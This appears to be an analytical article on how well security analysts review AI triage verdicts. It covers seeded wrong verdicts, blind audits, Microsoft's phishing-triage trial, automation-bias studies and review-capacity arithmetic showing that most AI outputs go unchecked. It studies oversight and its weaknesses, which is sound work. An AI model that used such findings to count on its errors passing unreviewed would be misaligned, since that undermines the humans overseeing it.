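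The two press accounts also differ on how many verdicts the software issued. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, which carries the company's announcement, applies the published percentages to all 138,475 alerts in the trials. That would mean the software closed about 88,600 alerts (64%) as false positives. The other account gives 8,047 closures and describes them as 64% of all verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts, or one for every eleven alerts. It also reports that the software escalated 1,875 alerts as real threats, which is 15% of 12,600 and matches the announced share. The percentages therefore appear to be based on the smaller total.

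The software's default settings may explain the missing verdicts. According to the documentation, it automatically analyzes only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher, up to 560 a day, and an alert outside an analyzed case gets no verdict. It is unclear whether the trials used those settings. If the 99.7% agreement rate is also based on the smaller total, analysts and software disagreed about 38 times in four months. If it is based on the larger total, they disagreed about 415 times.

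The meaning of the 99.7% agreement depends on whether the analysts saw the software's verdict before judging the alerts. If they didn't, it suggests that the software rarely departs from human judgment, though both could still miss the same attacks. If they did, the ceiling described above applies, so if 1% of the software's verdicts were wrong, the analysts corrected at most 30% of those errors. Neither the announcement nor the press accounts settle this, but analysts do see the verdict in the product's normal workflow.

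To override a verdict in that workflow, an analyst opens the alert, chooses another verdict from a list and submits the change. If Stellar Cyber counted every verdict that nobody overrode as agreement, alerts that nobody opened would raise the figure. The company recommends that analysts prioritize alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive. It separately advises them to review false positives regularly, but in this order they still reach a wrong benign verdict last.

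A Stellar Cyber spokeswoman told Help Net Security that the company keeps a human review step in the workflow because one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident". That is a reason to want reviewers who catch missed calls, but the 99.7% figure doesn't show that the company's customers have such reviewers.

CrowdStrike's accuracy claim likewise rests on agreement with its own experts. The company trained its model on millions of real triage decisions, which weakens the claim further to the extent that those decisions came from the same experts. The model would then have learned their mistakes along with their skill, and any mistake it shares with them counts as a success in the agreement rate.

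### Gaps measured in experiments

Experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can measure how often people accept right and wrong advice. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues gave 46 people a model's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation, and let them answer as they liked. They analyzed 122 questions on which the model had little confidence. Participants adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The 16-point gap shows that they exercised some judgment, but not much.

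The 61% includes some correct answers. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted one of its suggestions still answered correctly 22.0% of the time, presumably because one of the two suggestions was correct even though the model's main answer was not. That leaves about 48% of answers in which a participant adopted a wrong suggestion. An analyst reviewing a single verdict has no second suggestion that might be correct.

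The 61% also doesn't show that the model misled people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, because most would have been wrong anyway. Participants without help answered only 19.3% of these questions correctly, against 24.6% with the suggestions, a difference that could be chance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did find harm on a different task, judging whether statements were factually correct. Where the model was wrong, people who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people who saw none of it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that acceptance rates can't separate a person whom wrong advice has persuaded from one who would have erred alone. A SOC can use the acceptance rate to judge whether its approval step stops errors, but it needs the comparison with unaided people to judge whether showing the verdict does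 harm.

A ship-navigation experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) produced a similar gap. In it, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with an automated aid that recommended when to turn and in which direction. The aid recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios, and in eight of those it recommended the wrong direction. Students complied with 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones. In an earlier experiment with 72 students and only four wrong recommendations, the rates were 72% and 68%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

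The published figures for the later experiment are inconsistent. Pharmer and colleagues report 56.6% compliance with wrong advice overall, but 45.9% for left turns and 53.8% for right turns, and no average of those two rates can reach 56.6%. The true gap could be several points wider as a result.

Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, since the researchers programmed the aid to err only in the harder scenarios. Compliance fell from 80.6% in the easiest scenarios to 64.3% in the hardest, so students may have been wary of hard cases without spotting the errors. A security analyst who rejects every verdict on a complicated alert would also show a gap. That habit has some value if the model's errors are concentrated in complicated alerts, but a rule that sends those alerts for investigation would do the same without a reviewer.

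A SOC can't use these numbers in place of its own measurements. Both experiments tested laypeople, and the students saw a score after every scenario, whereas an analyst who closes a real attack as harmless usually gets no feedback. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices.

### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong verdict that a team deliberately places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The team can take an alert it knows came from a real or staged attack, attach a benign verdict, and mix it with ordinary alerts. Waiting for natural errors would take far longer, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time makes only about 50 errors in 5,000 verdicts, and the team would still have to find them.

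If analysts accept 30 of 50 seeded errors, their acceptance rate is 60%. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 46% and 74%. That is enough to show that the review is seriously flawed, but the sample is too small to distinguish a team that accepts half of the seeded errors from one that accepts two-thirds. A margin of seven points takes 200 seeded errors, and a margin of five points takes about 370.

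The team also needs the acceptance rate for right verdicts, which is easy to measure accurately because there are so many of them. If analysts accept 475 of 500 confirmed right verdicts, that rate is 95%, give or take two points. The gap between the two rates is then 35 points, give or take about 14, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 seeded errors.

Estimates for individual analysts are much less precise. If ten analysts each receive five seeded errors and one of them accepts three, that person's true rate of accepting wrong verdicts could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The margin for the whole team is calculated as if the 50 decisions were independent. If two or three analysts account for most of the wrong acceptances, the real uncertainty is larger than that margin. A team that accepts none of its 50 seeded errors could still have a true rate of up to about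 6%.

The method's main weakness is that the planted errors may not resemble the model's own. If a tester changes "malicious" to "benign" and leaves the explanation alone, the explanation will contradict the verdict and attentive analysts will notice. If the tester writes a new explanation, it may be more or less persuasive than anything the model would produce. Reusing errors the model has made solves this, but a team only has the errors that somebody discovered, which may be the ones that are easier to catch.

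Analysts who know a test is running may also check more carefully than usual. The planted alerts have to stay out of the records the model learns from. In Elastic's system, an analyst who approves a planted benign verdict would create a precedent for the next 30 days. Copies of old alerts are safer than live ones because nobody then closes a real attack for the sake of a test. Planted malicious verdicts also need a block on any action that approval would trigger.

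### A second review with the verdict hidden

A team can also have another analyst judge some of the same alerts without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. This exposes the model's own errors, including types that nobody would have thought to plant. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that applies this idea to the first review. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, and the tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. A SOC that did this for every alert would lose most of the time the model is supposed to save, so it is more practical on a sample.

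*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals. The audit estimates the share of approvals that were wrong. To work out the catch rate, a team also needs to know how many wrong verdicts analysts rejected. Suppose analysts reject 50 of 10,000 verdicts, and 20 of the rejected verdicts are wrong. A blind review of 500 of the 9,950 approved verdicts finds five more wrong ones, or 1%. That implies about 100 missed errors, so the catch rate is 20 out of about 120, or 17%. Because the audit found only five errors, the plausible range for the catch rate is about 8% to 38%.

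Microsoft gives a figure of up to 30 minutes per alert, so those 500 reviews could take 250 hours, more than six working weeks for one person. Second reviewers also make mistakes. If the model is wrong on 1% of alerts and a blind reviewer on 5%, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 59 alerts in every 1,000, and the reviewer will be wrong in about 50 of those. Somebody has to settle each disagreement, and comparing the verdicts won't catch alerts that both the model and the reviewer get wrong.

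The court study shows how much care a reliable reference answer takes. Worledge and colleagues trained law students on written guidelines, obtained three independent judgments for each case and took the majority view. Before the majority vote, the students agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the balance claimed. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.50, because most cases met the requirement and two careless readers would often have agreed. Kappa doesn't make agreement a reliable measure when reviewers have seen the verdict, because an analyst who copies every verdict scores a perfect 1.

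The audit found that 4% of 188 judgments the court granted had defects that should have barred them, and another 10% should have been for less money. No AI was involved in those decisions, so a SOC that finds many wrong approvals can't assume its model caused them.

### Time per approval

Most triage software can record how long an alert stays open before an analyst approves the verdict. This takes almost no effort and covers every approval. It is most useful for identifying approvals that were too fast for any check, such as fifty alerts closed within the same second.

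Above that minimum, review time is a poor measure of quality. The law students with the highlighted evidence were faster and more accurate, so a SOC that treated every short review as a failure would penalize analysts for using good evidence well. A long review doesn't show that the analyst judged the alert correctly either, since Lyell found that people can open the relevant information and still follow wrong advice. The recorded time also includes interruptions such as phone calls, and analysts who know that their manager watches the figure can inflate it by leaving the window open.

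Review time is more informative when compared with how long a proper review of the same material takes. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys spent an average of four minutes on each case, in which they had to verify more than a dozen requirements. The trained students took 14.1 minutes to apply the guidelines. The attorneys' short review time is consistent with the errors the audit found, but only the audit could show that the errors existed.

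*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that reviewers document a reason when they agree, not only when they disagree. Written reasons can be misleading, just as review times can. Elastic's one-click button fills in the closure notes, so the record contains an explanation whether or not the analyst had one. A team can still use very short review times and identical notes to decide which shifts, alert types or detection rules should receive the next seeded errors.

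## Experiments in which analysts were shown wrong verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomized trial by Microsoft in which 167 security analysts from outside the company sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's own triage agent, including wrong ones inserted deliberately to measure how often analysts accept them. The others worked without the agent, to measure how often analysts make the same mistakes on their own. Bono works for Microsoft.

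### Design of the trial

Bono drew 93 reported emails at random, and expert graders found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono constructed wrong verdicts to test the analysts with. He made ten wrong benign verdicts by taking malicious emails, reversing the label and replacing the agent's explanation with one written for a harmless email. For example, he gave a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made five wrong malicious verdicts in a similar way and checked that the borrowed explanations did not obviously contradict the emails.

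Each analyst received 25 emails, five of which were attacks. The verdicts were correct for 23 emails and wrong for two, with one attack labelled benign and one harmless email labelled malicious. For every email, the analyst could open a folder containing a screenshot, the message's source text, its links, pictures of the linked pages, and disarmed attachments. The analyst then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not escalate a doubtful case or go back.

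Analysts were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 52 people in the control group saw the emails in random order and read nothing about AI. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open its explanation in the folder. Their queue began with the five emails the agent had judged malicious. They also read that, on a very large sample, about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct. Those rates exactly matched their own queue, where four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 non-malicious verdicts were correct. The 59 in the Blind group got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but they saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

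Pay depended on accuracy and speed. A correctly identified attack earned four points and a correctly identified harmless email one point, because missing an attack is worse. Bono multiplied each person's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed and ranked everyone on the product. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort $35. An analyst in the Aware group who copied all 25 verdicts without opening a folder would have earned 35 of the 40 available points in a minute or two. The scheme therefore rewarded accepting the verdicts, and the reward for speed gave people in every group a reason to check less.

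### What the analysts did

The table gives the share of answers that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts reached the same answer unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
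| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

The last row matters most for missed attacks. When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the Aware group (26 of 56 people) agreed, while 17% of the control group (9 of 52) judged the same kind of email harmless on their own. The 95% confidence interval for this 29-point difference is about 13 to 46 points, so the harm is clear but its size is uncertain.

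Correct benign verdicts reduced false alarms. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, and the Aware group flagged 14%. When the four rows are weighted by their shares of the queue, the Aware group flagged about 3.2 of the 20 harmless emails and the control group about 7.1. Both groups caught about 4.1 of the five attacks, because the Aware group's small gain on the attacks the AI correctly flagged offset most of its loss on the one the AI wrongly cleared. Copying every verdict would have caught four attacks and raised one false alarm.

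The students in Skitka's experiment showed a similar pattern, but the wrong instructions they received were always to do something. In the Microsoft trial, trained people saw wrong verdicts that a real danger was benign, with reasons attached, and a control group shows what they would otherwise have done.

### The claim about rubber-stamping

In the trial's abstract, Bono claims that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". He bases this on the first and third rows, where any increase in the Aware group's agreement with the agent was within chance variation, and on the extra time the group spent on malicious emails. The restriction to malicious verdicts is necessary because the Aware group agreed with benign verdicts far more often than the control group did, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Bono describes the Aware analysts as less diligent on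 benign verdicts, but in his discussion section he drops the restriction and says that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts.

The narrower claim is also weaker than it looks. The six-point difference on wrong malicious verdicts has a 95% interval of about −13 to 24 points, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The trial does not establish that analysts treat the two kinds of verdict differently, either. The effect on wrong benign verdicts was about 24 points larger than the effect on wrong malicious ones, but the margin of error on that difference is about 25 points either way if the two effects are independent.

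The Aware group accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones, so it was not simply approving whatever it was shown. It accepted 88% of right malicious verdicts and 54% of wrong ones, a gap of 34 points. For benign verdicts the gap was 40 points. The group also caught a larger share of the wrong benign verdicts (54%) than of the wrong malicious ones (46%). Compared with the control group's unaided judgments, however, the wrong benign verdicts misled analysts more. Nearly half of the control group also mistook the harmless emails behind the wrong malicious verdicts for attacks, so showing those verdicts could add few errors. Control analysts recognized 83% of the attacks behind the wrong benign verdicts, compared with 54% for the Aware group.

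Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. From this and the figures above, he concludes that they need not review benign verdicts at all. Nobody in the trial worked that way. He calculated the 6.5 by keeping the Aware group's answers on malicious verdicts and letting the agent decide the rest, assuming it makes no errors. If the agent has 80% precision and recall and 20% of emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1. He used the Blind group to separate the sources of the gain, and attributes 83% of it to the shorter queue and 17% to seeing the verdicts and explanations.

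### Worse judgment, or a greater readiness to say "benign"?

An analyst can miss more attacks because they have become worse at telling attacks from harmless emails or because they now require stronger evidence before flagging an email. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. Sensitivity, d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of attacks a person flags, F is the share of harmless emails they flag, and z converts a share into its position on the standard normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is higher when a person is more inclined to answer "benign".

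For emails with a benign verdict, the table above supplies both rates:

| | Attacks caught (H) | False alarms (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 0.95 + 0.39 = 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Aware group | 54% | 14% | 0.10 + 1.08 = 1.18 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity fell by 0.16 and the criterion rose by 0.77. An analyst with the control group's sensitivity and the Aware group's criterion would catch about 57% of these attacks and raise false alarms on 12% of harmless emails. About 26 of the 29 percentage points lost in detection therefore came from analysts being more ready to say "benign", and about three from their being worse at telling attacks from harmless emails.

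Some of that readiness was justified, because a benign verdict is evidence that an email is safe. One email in five was an attack, but among emails with a benign verdict it was one in 20, as the Aware group had read. The rarer attacks are, the stronger the signs an analyst should require before flagging one. Under the trial's scoring, the control group's answers on the 20 emails with benign verdicts were worth about 15.7 points and the Aware group's about 18.5, while accepting every verdict would have earned 19. By the rules that set their pay, the Aware analysts were right to lean toward "benign", and leaning further would have earned them slightly more.

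With the verdicts, analysts raised about four fewer false alarms per queue on these emails (21% of 19) and missed 0.29 more attacks. They therefore avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each additional attack missed, when one benign verdict in 20 is wrong. However, a SOC may consider a missed attack far worse than four false alarms.

The calculation uses group averages. Each analyst saw only one attack with a benign verdict, so individual sensitivity cannot be calculated. Averages can also hide very different behavior. Suppose a fifth of the Aware group accepted every benign verdict without reading the email. The other four-fifths must then have caught 67.5% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 17.5% of harmless emails. Their sensitivity would be about 1.39, slightly higher than the control group's, and the whole apparent loss of discrimination would come from the fifth who didn't read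 the emails. A moderate shift by everyone would produce the same averages, but a manager would respond to it differently.

The small number of attacks also makes the sensitivity figures imprecise. If all answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 0.16 drop is about 0.5 either way, so sensitivity may have fallen considerably or even risen. The margin on the criterion shift is about 0.27, small enough to show that analysts became readier to say "benign". Both figures rest on the assumption that the evidence follows a normal curve with equal variance in attacks and harmless emails, which can't be tested with only one pair of rates per group.

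Experimenters avoid several of these problems by giving each person many cases. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated aid for recognizing targets, calculated sensitivity and response bias for each participant. Telling people which way the aid tended to err changed how their bias shifted between versions of the aid but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity.

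That result suggests another explanation for the Microsoft findings. The Aware group read that one in five malicious verdicts and one in 20 benign verdicts were wrong. This gave them good reason to examine malicious verdicts closely and trust benign ones, so the error rates may have produced the contrast, rather than anything about the two kinds of verdict. Analysts in a working SOC seldom have such figures, especially for benign verdicts, whose errors mostly go undiscovered.

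### Weaknesses of the trial

The constructed errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. The agent had classified all of these emails correctly, so the attacks given a wrong benign verdict were ones an AI model could recognize. Real errors are concentrated in emails that are hard for the model, and many of those may also be hard for people. The borrowed explanations described other messages, so they may also have been less persuasive than the agent's own would be. The verdict appeared on the main page and the explanation in a separate text file, and Bono does not report how many people opened that file.

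The wrong malicious verdicts covered only five emails, and the wrong benign verdicts covered ten. Control analysts flagged those five harmless emails 48% of the time and the other harmless emails 35% of the time, so the five apparently looked more suspicious. The result on whether analysts defer to malicious verdicts might have been different with five other emails.

The accuracy table also omits the Blind group. Comparing the Aware group with the control group mixes the effect of seeing a verdict with the effect of the reordered queue. After the first five emails, people in the Aware group went through 20 emails containing only one attack, while attacks kept appearing throughout the control group's queue. A long run of harmless messages could make anyone more likely to expect another. The Blind group had the same run without the verdicts, so its miss rate on the ten seeded attacks would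 show how much of the 29 points came from the order. Bono says he would compare the Aware group with both other groups, but publishes only the comparison with the control group.

The order of the emails also complicates the evidence on time. The Aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which he takes as a sign of careful review. But most of those emails were among the first five these analysts opened, when they were still learning the task and the folder layout. People tend to be slower at the start of an unfamiliar task, whatever the verdict.

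The timing table is labelled in seconds per email, but its figures make sense as minutes, with the last column evidently giving the time for the whole queue. The Aware group's times are 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for non-malicious emails and 50.5 for the full set, which can't be an average because it is larger than both of its parts. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 non-malicious emails at 1.8 minutes take 50 minutes, close to 50.5. The same calculation for the control group gives 57.5 minutes, against a published 56.9. The mistake doesn't affect the percentages, but a reader who took the label literally would conclude that analysts judged an email in two seconds. The time differences for non-malicious emails and for the whole queue were not statistically significant.

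Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%: three from the Aware group, six from the Blind group and four from the control group. The 167 participants are evidently those who remained, because the published percentages fit whole numbers of people in an Aware group of 56 and a control group of 52, but not in groups of 53 and 48. The rule could remove careless analysts from the control group but keep them in the Aware group. A control analyst who clicked at random risked exclusion, while an Aware analyst who copied every verdict without reading would score 92%. With so few exclusions, the effect on the 29-point difference is probably small.

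Sixteen of the 52 control analysts had less than a year's experience, compared with 11 of the 56 in the Aware group. The least experienced analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks, which Bono attributes to the time junior staff spend on reported phishing. The difference in experience would explain about one point of the 29-point gap between the groups.

Microsoft sells the agent, and the trial's conclusions favor buying it. This commercial interest affects the interpretation more than the data, since the paper reports the least flattering row of its accuracy table in full. Bono notes that he tested an early version, before the agent's general release.

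Disagreeing with the AI can also take more effort in practice than it did in the Microsoft trial, which could make acceptance more common. Both answers took one click in the trial, whereas Elastic has a one-click button only for agreeing with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favorable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

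### When people give up a right answer

The Microsoft trial compares groups, so it can't show which individuals would have caught the attack without seeing the verdict. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) came closer by recording people who changed their answers after consulting a language model. The participants were not security analysts. Thirty-four people from various backgrounds judged whether emails were phishing, with help from Llama 2, a small model from Meta, and 24 people with computer-science training judged whether network traffic showed an intrusion, with help from GPT-4. Everyone worked on some cases alone and on others with the assistant, which answered their questions in a chat.

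Three people switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one on the phishing task, and five did so on the intrusion task. People corrected a mistake by following the assistant 14 times on each task. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice eight times on phishing and six times on intrusions.

Those counts seem to favor the assistant, but they depend on how often it was wrong. Tariq and colleagues classified 9% of its 138 responses on phishing as incorrect, or about 12, and 13% of those on intrusions, or about six. If each wrong response reached a different person, people abandoned a correct answer after perhaps a quarter of the wrong phishing responses and most of the wrong intrusion responses. The numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they suggest that people defer to the assistant more on the task they understand less, since most people find traffic records harder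 to read than an email.

Average performance improved on both tasks. On the intrusion task, participants caught 58.5% of attacks alone and 75% with GPT-4, which caught half by itself. But everyone did the intrusion cases alone first and with the model second, so practice may account for part of the gain. On the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues varied the order, and the share of attacks caught rose less, from 91.2% to 94.2%.

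Another 2025 study, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson's *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, became known for the opposite finding. Help Net Security's article on it, *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), reported that people with a language model sometimes followed incorrect suggestions on harder security tasks. The study gave the same six tasks to 11 master's students without a model and ten who could use any model they liked. The students with a model did better on easy tasks. On one legitimate email that looked like phishing, 88% of them answered correctly, compared with 18% of the others.

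There is little evidence that the models misled anyone. Pekaric and colleagues write that students with a model often matched redundancy (spare copies of systems and data) to threats it does little against. But their chart shows that all ten of these students matched it to ransomware, one of the threats for which Pekaric and colleagues recommend it, while only 54.5% of the unaided students did. The better evidence is a single multiple-choice question on which several students with a model chose a wrong defense. The study planted no wrong advice and analyzed the students' answers rather than what the models told them, so it is unknown how many of these errors came from a model.

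The "not for everyone" in the headline refers to resilience, which the students rated on a six-item questionnaire about recovering from stress. Among the ten students with a model, resilience and accuracy correlated at 0.86. But the standard deviation of their resilience scores was only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation depends on differences of a point or two between a few people. On the hard tasks, where the model might have done harm, the correlation was 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

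### Wording, explanation and early mistakes

In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the assistant when it stated its conclusion definitely. Their regression coefficient corresponds to nearly five times the odds. About half of the responses were definite. This matters for wrong verdicts because a language model's mistakes can be worded as firmly as its correct answers.

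*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulated SOC, where an AI tool recommended priorities for alerts and some of its recommendations were deliberately misleading. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even when they had earlier been skeptical. Some accepted more and more recommendations as the session went on and spent less time on each. Others, who saw a misleading recommendation early, kept checking and overriding the tool long after it had become reliable.

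If this holds in practice, a SOC's first week with a triage agent could influence its analysts for months, but the study gives little support for that conclusion. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or the size of the effects. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have seen an early error. Some of the participants were not SOC analysts.

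Explanations could help analysts notice a wrong verdict or persuade them that it is right. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026), who works for Palo Alto Networks, tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, each of whom triaged 16 simulated alerts. Participants judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% when they read a short written rationale, 78% when a panel showed which changes in the evidence would change the AI's recommendation, and 82% when the display began with a confidence bar and let them open the rationale.

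Written rationales, which Microsoft's agent also provides, were the fastest to read, at 16.7 seconds per alert, but Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The accuracy figures combine alerts the AI got right with those it got wrong, and no group worked without AI, so the differences between styles don't show how often analysts caught wrong verdicts. Each person saw only four alerts in each style, which is little evidence for choosing an interface, and Rajhans calls the design advice preliminary.

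### Professionals and novices

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some grounds for thinking that it is mainly inexperienced people who follow wrong advice. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias, and three that found much weaker evidence of it, tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no reason to check the advice.

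The Microsoft trial meets that objection better than most because it paid working analysts for accuracy on a task from their own field. The wrong benign verdicts still misled many of them. Radiologists did no better in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

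In the Microsoft trial, aware analysts recognized 88% of attacks when the verdict was right and 54% when it was wrong. This 34-point drop is similar to the 37-point drop among the very experienced radiologists, although the percentages are not strictly comparable because the radiologists had more than two categories to choose from. Dratsch and colleagues showed each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions, so they could estimate an individual's tendency to follow wrong advice, which a single seeded error does not allow. But including that many errors made the tool wrong 30% of the time after its first ten suggestions, far more often than any product a SOC would keep.

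People in security can also distrust advice because it comes from an AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science judged recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. They disagreed more often when the researchers attributed a recommendation to an AI. Students with more security expertise tended to agree more. The students were judging advice on software vulnerabilities and could take their time, so the study is a weak guide to how analysts behave when working through an alert queue, but it is evidence that deference to AI isn't automatic.

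### Studies of working SOCs and a planned experiment

Field studies follow real analysts for longer than experiments do, but they lack known errors and a comparison group. *AI helps cybersecurity analysts focus on complex threats, study shows* (Knowles, 2025) reports that researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, followed 45 analysts at the security company eSentire for ten months. The analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that they preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. These findings may not apply to triage agents, because an analyst who asks a model to explain a command still makes the judgment, while a triage agent gives the analyst a finished verdict to accept or overturn.

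In a benchmark by Dropzone, which sells AI agents for SOCs, 148 security professionals investigated alerts with or without AI. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* reports that those with AI were faster and more accurate on average. Such an average can hide worse performance on wrong verdicts, as it did in the Microsoft trial.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, January 2026) reports no experiment with human analysts, though it is easy to mistake for one. Its "analyst" is a rule that escalates any alert above a set score. To represent a person who trusts the AI's confidence too much, Chowdhury and Tanvir raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, and one of their two detection models then missed 32,490 attacks instead of 23,693. The increase follows arithmetically from the stricter threshold. The paper also describes a study with 25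 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners, partly in the past tense, but Chowdhury and Tanvir state that they have left it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Microsoft trial by early October 2026.

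## How time pressure affects checking

Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes to review 400 verdicts, and a full check takes five minutes. The analyst can check only 20 verdicts, and if they pick those at random, they will check on average 5% of the wrong ones. If four of the 400 are wrong, there is an 81% chance that none of the four is among the 20, so even a careful analyst would finish most such shifts without seeing an error. A full check may also take longer than five minutes. Microsoft and Google put a manual analysis at up to 30 minutes, which would leave time to check only three verdicts.

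### How many verdicts a team can check

A team can check every verdict only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of verdicts, L is the time one check takes and C is the time its reviewers have. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses this inequality to argue that human review becomes nominal when AI output grows faster than the capacity to review it. The share of verdicts that can get a full check is C/(V × L), which is 5% when V = 400, L = 5 and C = 100. If the analyst approves the other 380 verdicts unread, and a full check exposes 80% of the errors it covers, the catch rate is 4%.

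A more accurate model does not change this ratio, but it does reduce the number of errors. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the team still receives 400 verdicts, about 1.9 wrong verdicts escape a random check instead of 3.8. But a team that trusts its model more may give it more alerts. If the volume doubles to 800, four verdicts are wrong again, the same number of checks covers only 2.5% of the queue, and 3.9 errors escape. More generally, Naito argues that the number of failures rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

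Hiring more reviewers helps less than it seems to if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The SOC in the example is already overloaded, so a second analyst would raise its coverage from 5% to 10%.

Naito's growth argument fits security less well than the inequality does. Naito describes it as a theory with assumed numbers. It was written for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit more material. But a SOC can reduce its alerts by tuning its detection rules, and respondents to Vectra AI's survey reported fewer alerts a day in 2025 than a year earlier.

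Analysts can also do better than checking verdicts at random. If the 20 verdicts with the lowest confidence scores include 40% of the wrong ones, checking those 20 could catch up to 40% of the errors in the same 100 minutes. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which was not true of the small models that Canale trained.

The analyst could instead spend 15 seconds on each of the 400 verdicts. This would catch more wrong verdicts than 20 perfect checks if it exposed more than 5% of them. Experiments on AI advice under time limits give some idea of how people handle wrong advice with so little time.

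### Experiments with a time limit

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, and an AI's prediction. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

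The 48% suggests that a quick look can help a lot, but the task was easy to do quickly. All the evidence was ten facts on one screen, whereas the evidence about an alert is spread over several systems. The researchers also chose cases that the AI had originally judged correctly, so people had a fair chance of noticing the errors.

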